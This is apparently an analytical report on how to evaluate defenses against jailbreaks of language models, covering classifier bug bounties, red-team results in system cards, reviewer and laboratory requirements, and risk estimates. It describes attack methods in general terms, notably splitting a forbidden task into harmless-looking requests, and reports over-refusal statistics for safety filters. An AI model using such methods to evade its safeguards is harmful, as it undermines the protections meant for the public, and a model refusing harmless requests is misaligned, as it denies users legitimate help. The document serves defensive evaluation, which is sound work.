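| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, all eight answered | Refusals on real traffic | Relative cost |
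|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in compute is large and hard to dispute. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the classifiers now add about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

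The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the production and last-generation systems were equally easy to break, chance would produce a split at least this favorable to the production system about 15% of the time. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce no complete success about a third of the time.

Anthropic also changed the rules for the two newest systems by raising the top reward to $35,000, giving participants sample questions with grading criteria, and replacing four of the eight questions. Most of these changes should have helped attackers, so the real improvement may be larger than the table shows, but the new questions could have been harder.

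Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak of the production system depends on the definition. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk vulnerability meets that definition, since it must have elicited answers to six or seven of the eight questions. When they say that nobody found a universal jailbreak, they apply the stricter standard of all eight.

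Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, but the baseline for that figure is the 0.38-point increase measured on 5,000 conversations in 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%. The two intermediate systems also refused less than the production one.

The 0.05% is also the share of all traffic that the system flagged, not a false-positive rate. Attacks are rare, so many of the flags may be false alarms, but the paper doesn't report how many were.

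### Attackers with better access

A bounty measures what its participants can do in the time they choose to spend. For example, the table shows zero for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Government testers have had similar success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after deployment, including several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to redesign the system. They had internal documents, the classifiers' scores and unprotected models to practice on. Ordinary attackers lack these, so the results don't show how easily they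 could do the same.

In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

### When a partial jailbreak is enough

The dispute over definitions mattered in practice in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. The safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate cannot be compared with the 0.05% above because it counts whole sessions and covers more subjects.

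SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an outside hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken the model, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Then, on June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes Anthropic describing the problem as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which the government evidently thought serious enough to act on.

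The controls ended on June 30, and Anthropic called for a shared standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The result is a useful check on the repair, but it covers one known attack and doesn't measure how the classifier would handle a new one.

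### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic avoided several common mistakes. It let motivated outsiders adapt their attacks, measured refusals on real traffic, and published results that made its system look worse. But outside researchers can't repeat most of the measurements. Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of the system for security reasons, and Anthropic has good reason not to publish successful prompts for weapons questions. Readers therefore can't rescore the reports with another judge, as researchers did for academic defenses, or see how many of the refusals went to attackers and how many to chemists.

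Outsiders also can't confirm that the filters are running. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Red-teaming would not have revealed this, because red-teamers attack a system with the filters switched on.

Real misuse may also look different from a fixed list of questions. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. Since June 2026, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. That misuse may not have involved weapons or jailbreaks, so it isn't evidence that the classifiers failed, but Anthropic could find it only by looking at real traffic.

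## What reviewers should require of a defense paper

Few academic teams can pay 183 people to attack a defense, as Anthropic did. Reviewers are the only independent check on most defense papers, and they usually read a paper before anyone outside the team has tried to break the defense. They rarely have time to retest it themselves, but they can require evidence that makes a later retest less likely to overturn the paper's results.

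The table lists nine proposed requirements. Their order matters because a failure near the top makes the results further down hard to interpret. The costs are rough estimates for a team that has already built its defense and can run it.

| Requirement and reason | Needed for acceptance | Good practice | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threat model, because no result can refute a vague claim | The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, assuming that the attacker knows the design | Results at several budgets | An hour of writing |
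| An adaptive attack, because researchers tuned the standard ones on other targets | An attack optimized against the complete defense, and a serious attempt by hand | Attackers from outside the team | A few hundred dollars and some weeks of work |
| Evidence that the attack works, because a broken attack also scores 0% | High success on the undefended model, and a success rate that no longer rises when the budget doubles | A planted-solution test (explained below) | Two or three more runs |
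| Unseen attacks and data, because a detector can learn its sources | One kind of attack and one dataset that played no part in building the defense | Prompts newer than the defense | Minutes for a probe, days for a retrained model |
| Baselines, because something simpler may do as well | The undefended model, a self-reminder and one strong defense that anyone can download | The best existing defense at the same FPR and cost | One more evaluation per baseline |
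| Over-refusal at a fixed FPR, because blocking everything also scores 0% | The share of each kind of attack caught at 1% FPR on real users' prompts, or refusal rates if the defense has no threshold | Several sources of harmless prompts | One answer per prompt |
| A checked judge, because its errors can imitate a defense's effect | About 100 answers from the defended model that a person has read | Two judges, and two readers whose agreement the paper reports | About a day |
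| Intervals and exact versions, because chance and updates both move the ASR | A confidence interval for each main result, and the model's version, compression and settings | Results for every request | Almost nothing |
| Access, because outsiders find mistakes that reviewers miss | Code, or a way for reviewers to query the defense | Public code and weights, with one command that runs everything | A few days |

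### Who proposed what

Most of these requirements are older than jailbreak defenses. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues sorted common flaws by severity. They considered a missing threat model, adaptive attack or basic check on the attack serious enough to invalidate a paper's whole claim, and put missing code and models in the same category. They also recommended judging robustness request by request, so that a request counts as lost if any attack succeeds on it:

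worst-case ASR = requests that at least one attack gets answered ÷ all requests

If five attacks each succeed on 10% of requests, the share of requests on which at least one of them succeeds could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and a table with one row per attack doesn't show where in that range it falls.

Tramèr and colleagues give the most useful advice on the adaptive attack. They recommend attacking the complete defense, looking for the one or two components it depends on, and checking that the search objective measures success. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the adaptive attacks in the papers they retested. They also describe how they arrived at each attack, which most attack papers leave out. Reviewers can ask defense authors for a similar record, since a list of failed ideas that explains why each one failed is much better evidence than a sentence saying that an adaptive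 attack failed. Nasr and colleagues add that authors should try to break their defense by hand.

Arp and colleagues supply much of the advice on data and baselines. They recommend that researchers set their test data aside early and not remove examples with doubtful labels from it. They also recommend comparing a new method with simple models and, where possible, with methods that don't use machine learning.

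The 1% false-positive rate comes from Tehabsim and colleagues, who would keep 5% as a second setting for comparison with older papers. Measuring a 1% rate takes a fair number of harmless prompts. If a detector flags 10 out of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%. But each prompt needs only one answer, so Beyer and colleagues think even teams with little computing power can use large samples.

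Beyer and colleagues also suggest checking 100 judged answers. If a reader disagrees with the judge on five of them, the interval for the judge's error rate runs from 1.6% to 11%, which is enough to expose a very bad judge but not to correct an ASR precisely. Luo and Han went further and compared four judges with human labels. The judge also has to be independent of the defense. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a defense could use the judge's model to filter answers. The defense would then get a perfect score by definition, even if the judge missed many harmful answers.

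In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz and colleagues list the details that identify a model, such as its version, how and when the researchers accessed it, and the exact revision of an open model. They also maintain a public website of guidelines that others can add to.

### Planting a solution to test the attack

Small mistakes can seriously weaken an attack without causing an error message. In one experiment by Beyer and colleagues, mishandling an invisible space token lowered GCG's success rate by 28%. Doubling the attack's budget wouldn't necessarily reveal such a mistake, because the attack may stop improving due to the mistake rather than the defense.

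Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a more direct check for image defenses. They alter the defended classifier so that a successful attack certainly exists, then see whether the attack from the defense paper can find one. The method treats the classifier as two parts, a large one that turns a picture into features and a final layer that reads a label from them. If the threat model lets an attacker change a picture by at most ε, the test works as follows:

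1. Take a test picture and make many copies with changes clearly smaller than ε, and others with changes of exactly ε.
2. Run all the copies through the unchanged feature layers.
3. Train a new final layer to give the original and the slightly changed copies one label, and the copies at distance ε another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
4. Run the paper's attack on the new classifier, starting from the original picture. The copies at distance ε are planted solutions, so at least one allowed change is certain to flip the label.
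5. Try a similar number of random changes, to see how easy the planted solutions are to find by luck.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the passing score at 0.95. The test leaves the feature layers unchanged, so anything in them that hinders the attack on the real defense should also hinder it in the test.

Defenses with a detector need two versions of the test. In one, the planted pictures escape the detector, as a real attack's pictures must. In the other, the attack must find a picture that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

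Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original attacks on thirteen published defenses, and the attacks on eleven of them failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses. One of the remaining two had reported a robust accuracy of 60.15%, the share of pictures the classifier still labelled correctly under attack. The attack used to measure this scored only 0.04 on the test. The evaluation code had let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. The other defense used a detector that the original attack did not target. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

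The test makes mistakes, and two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the attack worked properly, but the researchers had aimed it against the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's errors. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Four later attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defenses. Readers therefore shouldn't trust a low success rate from an attack that fails the test, but the failure is little evidence of whether the defense works.

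How well the idea applies to language models depends on what the attacker can change. It should work almost unchanged for attacks on embeddings, which are continuous like image pixels. It would have been a natural check on the badly tuned attack in the Circuit Breakers paper. It also suits detectors that read a model's activations, since a team can retrain the final readout without changing the activations.

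This test is harder to design for text attacks. Rando and colleagues note that a jailbreak can be any text and that programs search text poorly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible twenty-token suffixes. If only one worked and near misses didn't help the search, every attack would fail and the test would be uninformative. A usable test would have to plant a broad family of solutions and measure how often random search finds one. For example, a team could train a copy of the defended model to output a harmless password in response to many related prompts, which would also remove the need for a judge. However, the extra training might damage the defense, a problem that the image version mostly avoids.

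For now, reviewers should treat the planted-solution test as good practice rather than a condition for acceptance. Carlini and colleagues describe an easier substitute: attacking a deliberately weakened version of the defense. For instance, if a defense scrambles each prompt at random, the team can choose the scrambling in advance. If the attack still fails, it probably has a bug.

### What a paper can claim if it meets only some requirements

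A paper with gaps may still be worth publishing if its title and abstract claim less.

| What is missing | What the paper can still claim |
|---|---|
| A threat model | Nothing about security, though the method may be interesting |
| An adaptive attack, or evidence that it works | The defense stops the listed attacks when nobody has adapted them |
| Unseen attacks and data | The defense works on prompts much like those used to build it |
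| A strong baseline | The defense improves on the undefended model and on whatever else the team tested |
| Detection at a low FPR | The detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts on average |
| A checked judge | Only effects too large for judge errors to explain |
| A second model | The result holds for one version of one model |

Carlini and colleagues would be stricter about static tests, which they say have "very limited utility". But a filter that stops copied jailbreaks helps a company whose users mostly copy them. To show that a filter does this, a shared benchmark is better than a team's own selection of attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, aims to standardize the whole evaluation process so that differences in method aren't mistaken for differences in robustness.

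Static tests are more conclusive when the defense fails than when it passes. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) deliberately uses publicly circulating prompts and assumes an attacker who doesn't know which defense is running. If a defense's assumptions fail even under these conditions, its designers can't claim it is robust against stronger attackers.

Tests on unseen attacks and adaptive tests also support different claims, so a good result on one can't make up for leaving out the other. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, explains that unseen attacks measure how well a defense generalizes within a stated range of attacks, while a new adaptive attack shows whether the defense has opened or closed routes for an attacker.

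Some papers don't need to claim security. Rando and colleagues distinguish research on real vulnerabilities from research that aims at scientific understanding, and want every paper to state which kind it is. A paper showing that a model represents jailbreaks in a particular way can be good science even if an attacker could easily evade a detector built on that finding.

### A short model review

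Here is an invented abstract of a familiar type:

> We present a detector that reads a language model's internal activations. We tested it on Llama-3-8B with 100 AdvBench requests and five popular attacks, including GCG and PAIR. It reduces the attack success rate from 31% to 0%, with an AUROC of 0.99 and no loss on standard benchmarks. It is also robust to adaptive attacks. Our method secures language models against jailbreaks.

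A reviewer might answer as follows, recommending a major revision:

1. Say what the attacker knows and how many attempts they get. In particular, can they see the detector's score?
2. Describe the adaptive attack, including the versions that failed. Report its success without the detector and with twice the budget.
3. If the 31% counts requests that any of the five attacks got answered, the other 69 requests barely tested the detector. For 0 successes out of 31, the 95% interval runs up to 11%.
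4. State which attacks and datasets you used to build the detector, and test it on at least one of each that you didn't.
5. Add a linear probe on the same activations, a self-reminder and a strong filter that anyone can download.
6. Replace the AUROC as the main result with the share of each kind of attack caught at 1% FPR on real users' prompts. Standard benchmarks rarely contain the harmless prompts that a detector is likely to block.
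7. Read about 100 of the answers. With a reported rate of 0%, the error to look for is a harmful answer that the judge missed.
8. Give the exact model version and settings, and let reviewers run the code.
9. Change the last sentence. One model can't support a claim about language models in general. Without a convincing adaptive attack, the paper can claim that the detector stopped five known attacks on Llama-3-8B.

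Reviewers can also push authors toward weaker evaluations. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reprints a review of a paper on jailbreaks by human red-teamers. The reviewer reasonably objects that the paper tested a single model and that the attacks it compared had different budgets. But the reviewer also objects that red-teamers vary in skill, and gives this as one reason researchers use automated attacks. Authors who switched to automated attacks in response would lose their strongest attackers, since people collectively outdid automated search in the 2025 retest of twelve defenses.

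### Three objections

Universities can often afford this kind of testing, though the most common objection is that they can't. GCG is very slow with its default settings, but according to Beyer and colleagues, it often does well with far fewer steps, and PAIR needs less than a quarter of the computation, not counting the judge. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran a full adaptive test for less than $200, and trying to break a defense by hand mainly takes time. A team can also test fewer requests, as long as it uses a fixed, published subset. Beyer and colleagues warn that if every team picks its own, later researchers have to rerun all the baselines, which increases the field's total computation. Released code saves even more work. When Carlini and two colleagues retested the image defenses of 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as evaluating them.

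Reviewers should not reject a paper because the team can't afford an adaptive attack, but in fairness to readers, they should require the paper to claim robustness only against the attacks the team tested.

Another worry is that publishing successful attacks helps criminals. Nasr and colleagues accept that people could misuse their methods, but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous because companies would go on trusting defenses that don't work. Their argument is convincing for defenses on small open models, since anyone who has the weights can already train the model to stop refusing. It is weaker for a filter that protects a public service, where authors can publish the kind of attack, the effort it took and its success rate, and share the prompts only with reviewers and the affected company. Withholding an attack also makes more work for other researchers, as Chen, Peng and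 colleagues found when they had to rebuild the unreleased search attack.

The best-supported objection is that adaptive tests will become a ritual. This had already happened with image defenses by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen, nearly all of which had come with adaptive tests. Checklists can become a ritual too. After Carlini and colleagues published their checklist, *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) added an appendix that answers it item by item. Under "threat model", the appendix mostly lists components that the defense lacks, such as a detector, and never sets out the attacker's goals and capabilities. Under "adaptive attacks", it names three attacks, two of them standard. The paper did run a fair variety of attacks, but readers learn little about them from the completed checklist.

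Conference procedures have similar gaps. NeurIPS accepted the Circuit Breakers paper without error bars, and the reproducibility check for JBShield at USENIX Security did not cover the adaptive-attack result that later failed to hold up.

Carlini and colleagues begin their list with a warning not to follow it mindlessly, and they note that some of the strongest defenses they knew didn't satisfy every item. Reviewers should apply the nine requirements above with the same caution. A reviewer who has time for only one question could ask the authors what they would try next if someone paid them to break their own defense. If they name a promising attack, they should try it before the paper is published.

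## What laboratories should require before relying on a defense

A laboratory about to release a model has to ask whether the whole system, including filters, monitoring and account bans, keeps the risk of that release low enough, while a reviewer asks whether a defense does what its paper claims. A filter that misses a tenth of attacks may be good enough if the laboratory bans people who keep trying, but even a much better filter may not be enough for a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

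Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* divides the decision into four steps: assess the risk without safeguards, add safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and decide whether to accept it. Jailbreak tests mainly inform the third step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a single failure may matter little to that assessment, because refusals, blocks and bans have many chances to stop someone who needs repeated help to make a weapon.

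### What two recent system cards report

Developers publish most of their jailbreak results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 both appeared in the first days of September 2026. The Fable 5.1 tests below are about cybersecurity.

| Model | Attacker | Type of attack | Stated effort | Result |
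|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's attack program | Adaptive | Up to 400 calls | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.1 | Trajectory Labs, an outside company | Adaptive | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Fable 5.1 | 10a Labs, an outside company | Not stated | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Fable 5.1 | Attack program from Gray Swan, an outside company | Not stated | 24 coding scenarios, 200 questions | No working exploits, useful answers to 2 questions |
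| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's attack programs | Static | Not stated | Refused 91.5% to 98.3%, depending on the subject |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's attack programs, over several messages | Adaptive | Several budgets | More robust than earlier models |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's attack programs, with inside information | Static and adaptive | At least 200,000 GPU-hours | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block |
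| GPT-6 Astra | Four outside companies | Adaptive | Not stated | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The static test probably exaggerates Astra's progress. The refusal rate on high-risk biology prompts rose from 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.3% for Astra, but OpenAI's programs had written those prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, which favors the newer model. Some evidence does support the improvement. Half the prompts came from an attack program that had not supplied training data, and the adaptive multi-message attacks also did worse against Astra. OpenAI ran the static and multi-message tests on the model without its production filters, and the last two tests in the table on the protected system.

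The effort figures are hard to compare. The 200,000 GPU-hours cover one part of OpenAI's automated testing and count only the computing used by the model under attack. The 74 hours are easier to interpret, but finding nothing in that time is still compatible with one success every 25 hours, by the same rule of thumb as for Anthropic's bug bounty (3 ÷ hours). Anthropic's other tests add some confidence, but nobody can convert their calls and prompts into hours.

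Trajectory Labs also came closer than the table suggests. Its testers reported 11 possible breaks. In ten, they had split a forbidden task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided. That would make the result much less worrying, but the card includes no test of the less capable model alone on the same four tasks, which would be the obvious baseline.

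Both cards report over-refusal, but the headline figures leave out important cases. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless requests through Anthropic's API and 0.34% on its website. Those tests ran without the production classifiers, which Anthropic says still block some harmless cybersecurity work, and more often than the classifiers on Opus 5. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests overall, but in its own biology test the rate doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%.

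### Official guidance and what is binding

The UK AI Security Institute has published a step-by-step plan for judging safeguards. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve.
2. Describe the safeguards they will use.
3. Collect evidence of whether those safeguards are sufficient.
4. Plan how to keep assessing them after release.
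5. Justify why the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The first and last steps distinguish this process from a research evaluation because they require a developer to say how much protection is enough.

These principles are voluntary, as is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which isn't meant for academics who build systems only for research. In the US, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is draft guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes emerging practice among developers and is also non-binding.

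Two laws bind the largest developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to safeguards that withstand attacks such as jailbreaking. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic's compliance framework covers both laws. Neither law sets a maximum attack success rate or a minimum number of testing hours, so developers still largely decide how hard to test and what counts as passing.

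### Six requirements before release

A laboratory could reasonably hold itself to the following six requirements.

1. **Outside testers who know the design.** The testers should not belong to the team that built the defense, and they should know how all of it works. OpenAI's four outside companies could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, which helps a lot but falls short of full knowledge. OpenAI's own testers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

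2. **A stated effort.** The laboratory should report hours, queries and money for each group of testers. "No jailbreak found" after 74 hours and after 7,400 hours are very different results.

3. **Tests of the deployed system and of each layer.** SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows why both matter. With the filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. With the production safeguards on, the system refused them all. Testing only the complete system would have hidden the weak layer, and testing only the model would have overstated the danger to the public. The tests should also cover tasks split across conversations and accounts, since a filter that reads one conversation can't see the whole.

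4. **A bar set in advance.** The June 2026 dispute that SecurityWeek reported, over whether an outsider had really jailbroken Fable 5, shows what happens without an agreed bar. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a severity scale. It rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. OpenAI's criteria include a useful further check, which is whether the model still performs well after the jailbreak. A laboratory should write down which scores would delay a release before it sees any results.

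5. **Retesting when the model or the attacks change.** OpenAI trains its activation-based filters separately for each model because activation patterns differ. Refusals can also get worse between versions, as SecureBio found when it compared the early GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI lists new methods of getting around safeguards among the outside developments that can affect what users get from a model. Even a modest update deserves new tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update to two smaller models, has its own section on jailbreaks.

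6. **A plan for when the defense fails.** Someone needs the authority to restrict the model at short notice, and users need something to fall back on. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, already answers requests that Fable 5.1's classifiers flag. In an emergency, a company could route a whole subject to the weaker model this way instead of withdrawing the stronger one. The plan should include regular checks that the filters are running, given that Anthropic's were off for some traffic for 11 months.

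The second and fourth requirements cost almost nothing. The first is expensive, but a company that can run automated attacks for 200,000 GPU-hours can probably afford more than 74 hours of outside testing.

### From test results to a claim about risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example for misuse safeguards, in which a developer measures how much effort it takes to bypass the safeguards and estimates how much misuse requiring that effort would prevent. The following simplified version uses invented numbers.

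Suppose a laboratory decides in advance that a release may add at most 0.001 serious incidents a year, or one in a thousand years. Outside testers then spend 3,000 hours on the system and find no jailbreak that meets the agreed definition. The argument has four steps:

1. Finding nothing in 3,000 hours puts the success rate, with 95% confidence, at no more than one per 1,000 hours.
2. The laboratory estimates that 200 people a year will make a serious attempt and spend 20 hours each. Their 4,000 hours would produce at most about four jailbreaks.
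3. Account monitoring stops 90% of the people who succeed before they get enough help, which leaves 0.4 a year.
4. One in 1,000 people who get full help goes on to cause serious harm.

expected incidents per year = (3 ÷ 3,000) × (200 × 20) × (1 − 0.9) × 0.001 = 0.0004

Without safeguards, all 200 people would get full help, and the expected number would be 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year. On these figures, the safeguards reduce the risk 500-fold, and the release meets the bar.

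The last step is the weakest, because no jailbreak test measures how often help from a model leads to harm. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the estimates of harm in its threat models as highly uncertain. If the chance of harm were one in 100 instead of one in 1,000, the result would be 0.004, four times the bar. The number of attackers is also a guess. The 500-fold reduction depends on neither figure, so the tests are much better evidence that the safeguards greatly reduce the risk than that the risk is low.

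Even the reduction depends on monitoring still working after the filters fail, and layers often fail together. If monitoring stopped nobody, the expected number would again be 0.004.

The calculation also treats attackers as working alone. If one of them posts a working jailbreak, all 200 can use it, and the rate rises to 200 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year even if monitoring still stops 90% of them. A laboratory that blocks the jailbreak within a week adds about 0.0004 expected incidents, about as many as it would expect in an ordinary year. One that takes three months adds 0.005, which is five times the bar. Repair speed therefore matters as much as the test results, and a laboratory should measure it in drills.

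The first step is also flawed because it assumes that attackers are no better than the testers and that successes come at a steady rate. In Anthropic's public demonstration of Constitutional Classifiers, all four successes came in the last two days.

### How much to disclose

Developers reply that publishing everything would help attackers. OpenAI's leadership based its decision to release Astra on an internal report, and the company's public account of the model's safeguards summarizes that report without the details attackers could use. As with research papers, the risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold successful prompts, along with exact thresholds and detailed weapons scenarios, but a poor reason to withhold how long the testers worked, how many there were, or how often the filters block harmless requests.

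The usual compromise is to share sensitive details with independent evaluators. OpenAI showed its biological threat scenarios to selected outside parties. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it gave SecureBio several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio got access on October 26, reported its first findings on October 30, received an updated version on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. This schedule gave OpenAI enough time to fix the missing refusals but left SecureBio only a week to test the updated version.

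This arrangement is weak because the company chooses the evaluators, controls their access and often decides what counts as a break. Anthropic reviewed the 11 possible breaks that Trajectory Labs reported and concluded that one was permitted work and the rest depended on requests its policy allows. That may be right, but the card presents Anthropic's reading of the transcripts, not the testers'. Evaluators should be free to publish their conclusions, as SecureBio did, along with what access they had and what they couldn't check.

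Outsiders can also test a released model without an invitation. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests, with an open-source toolkit. Such tests come too late to influence the release, but the laboratory can't choose who runs them.
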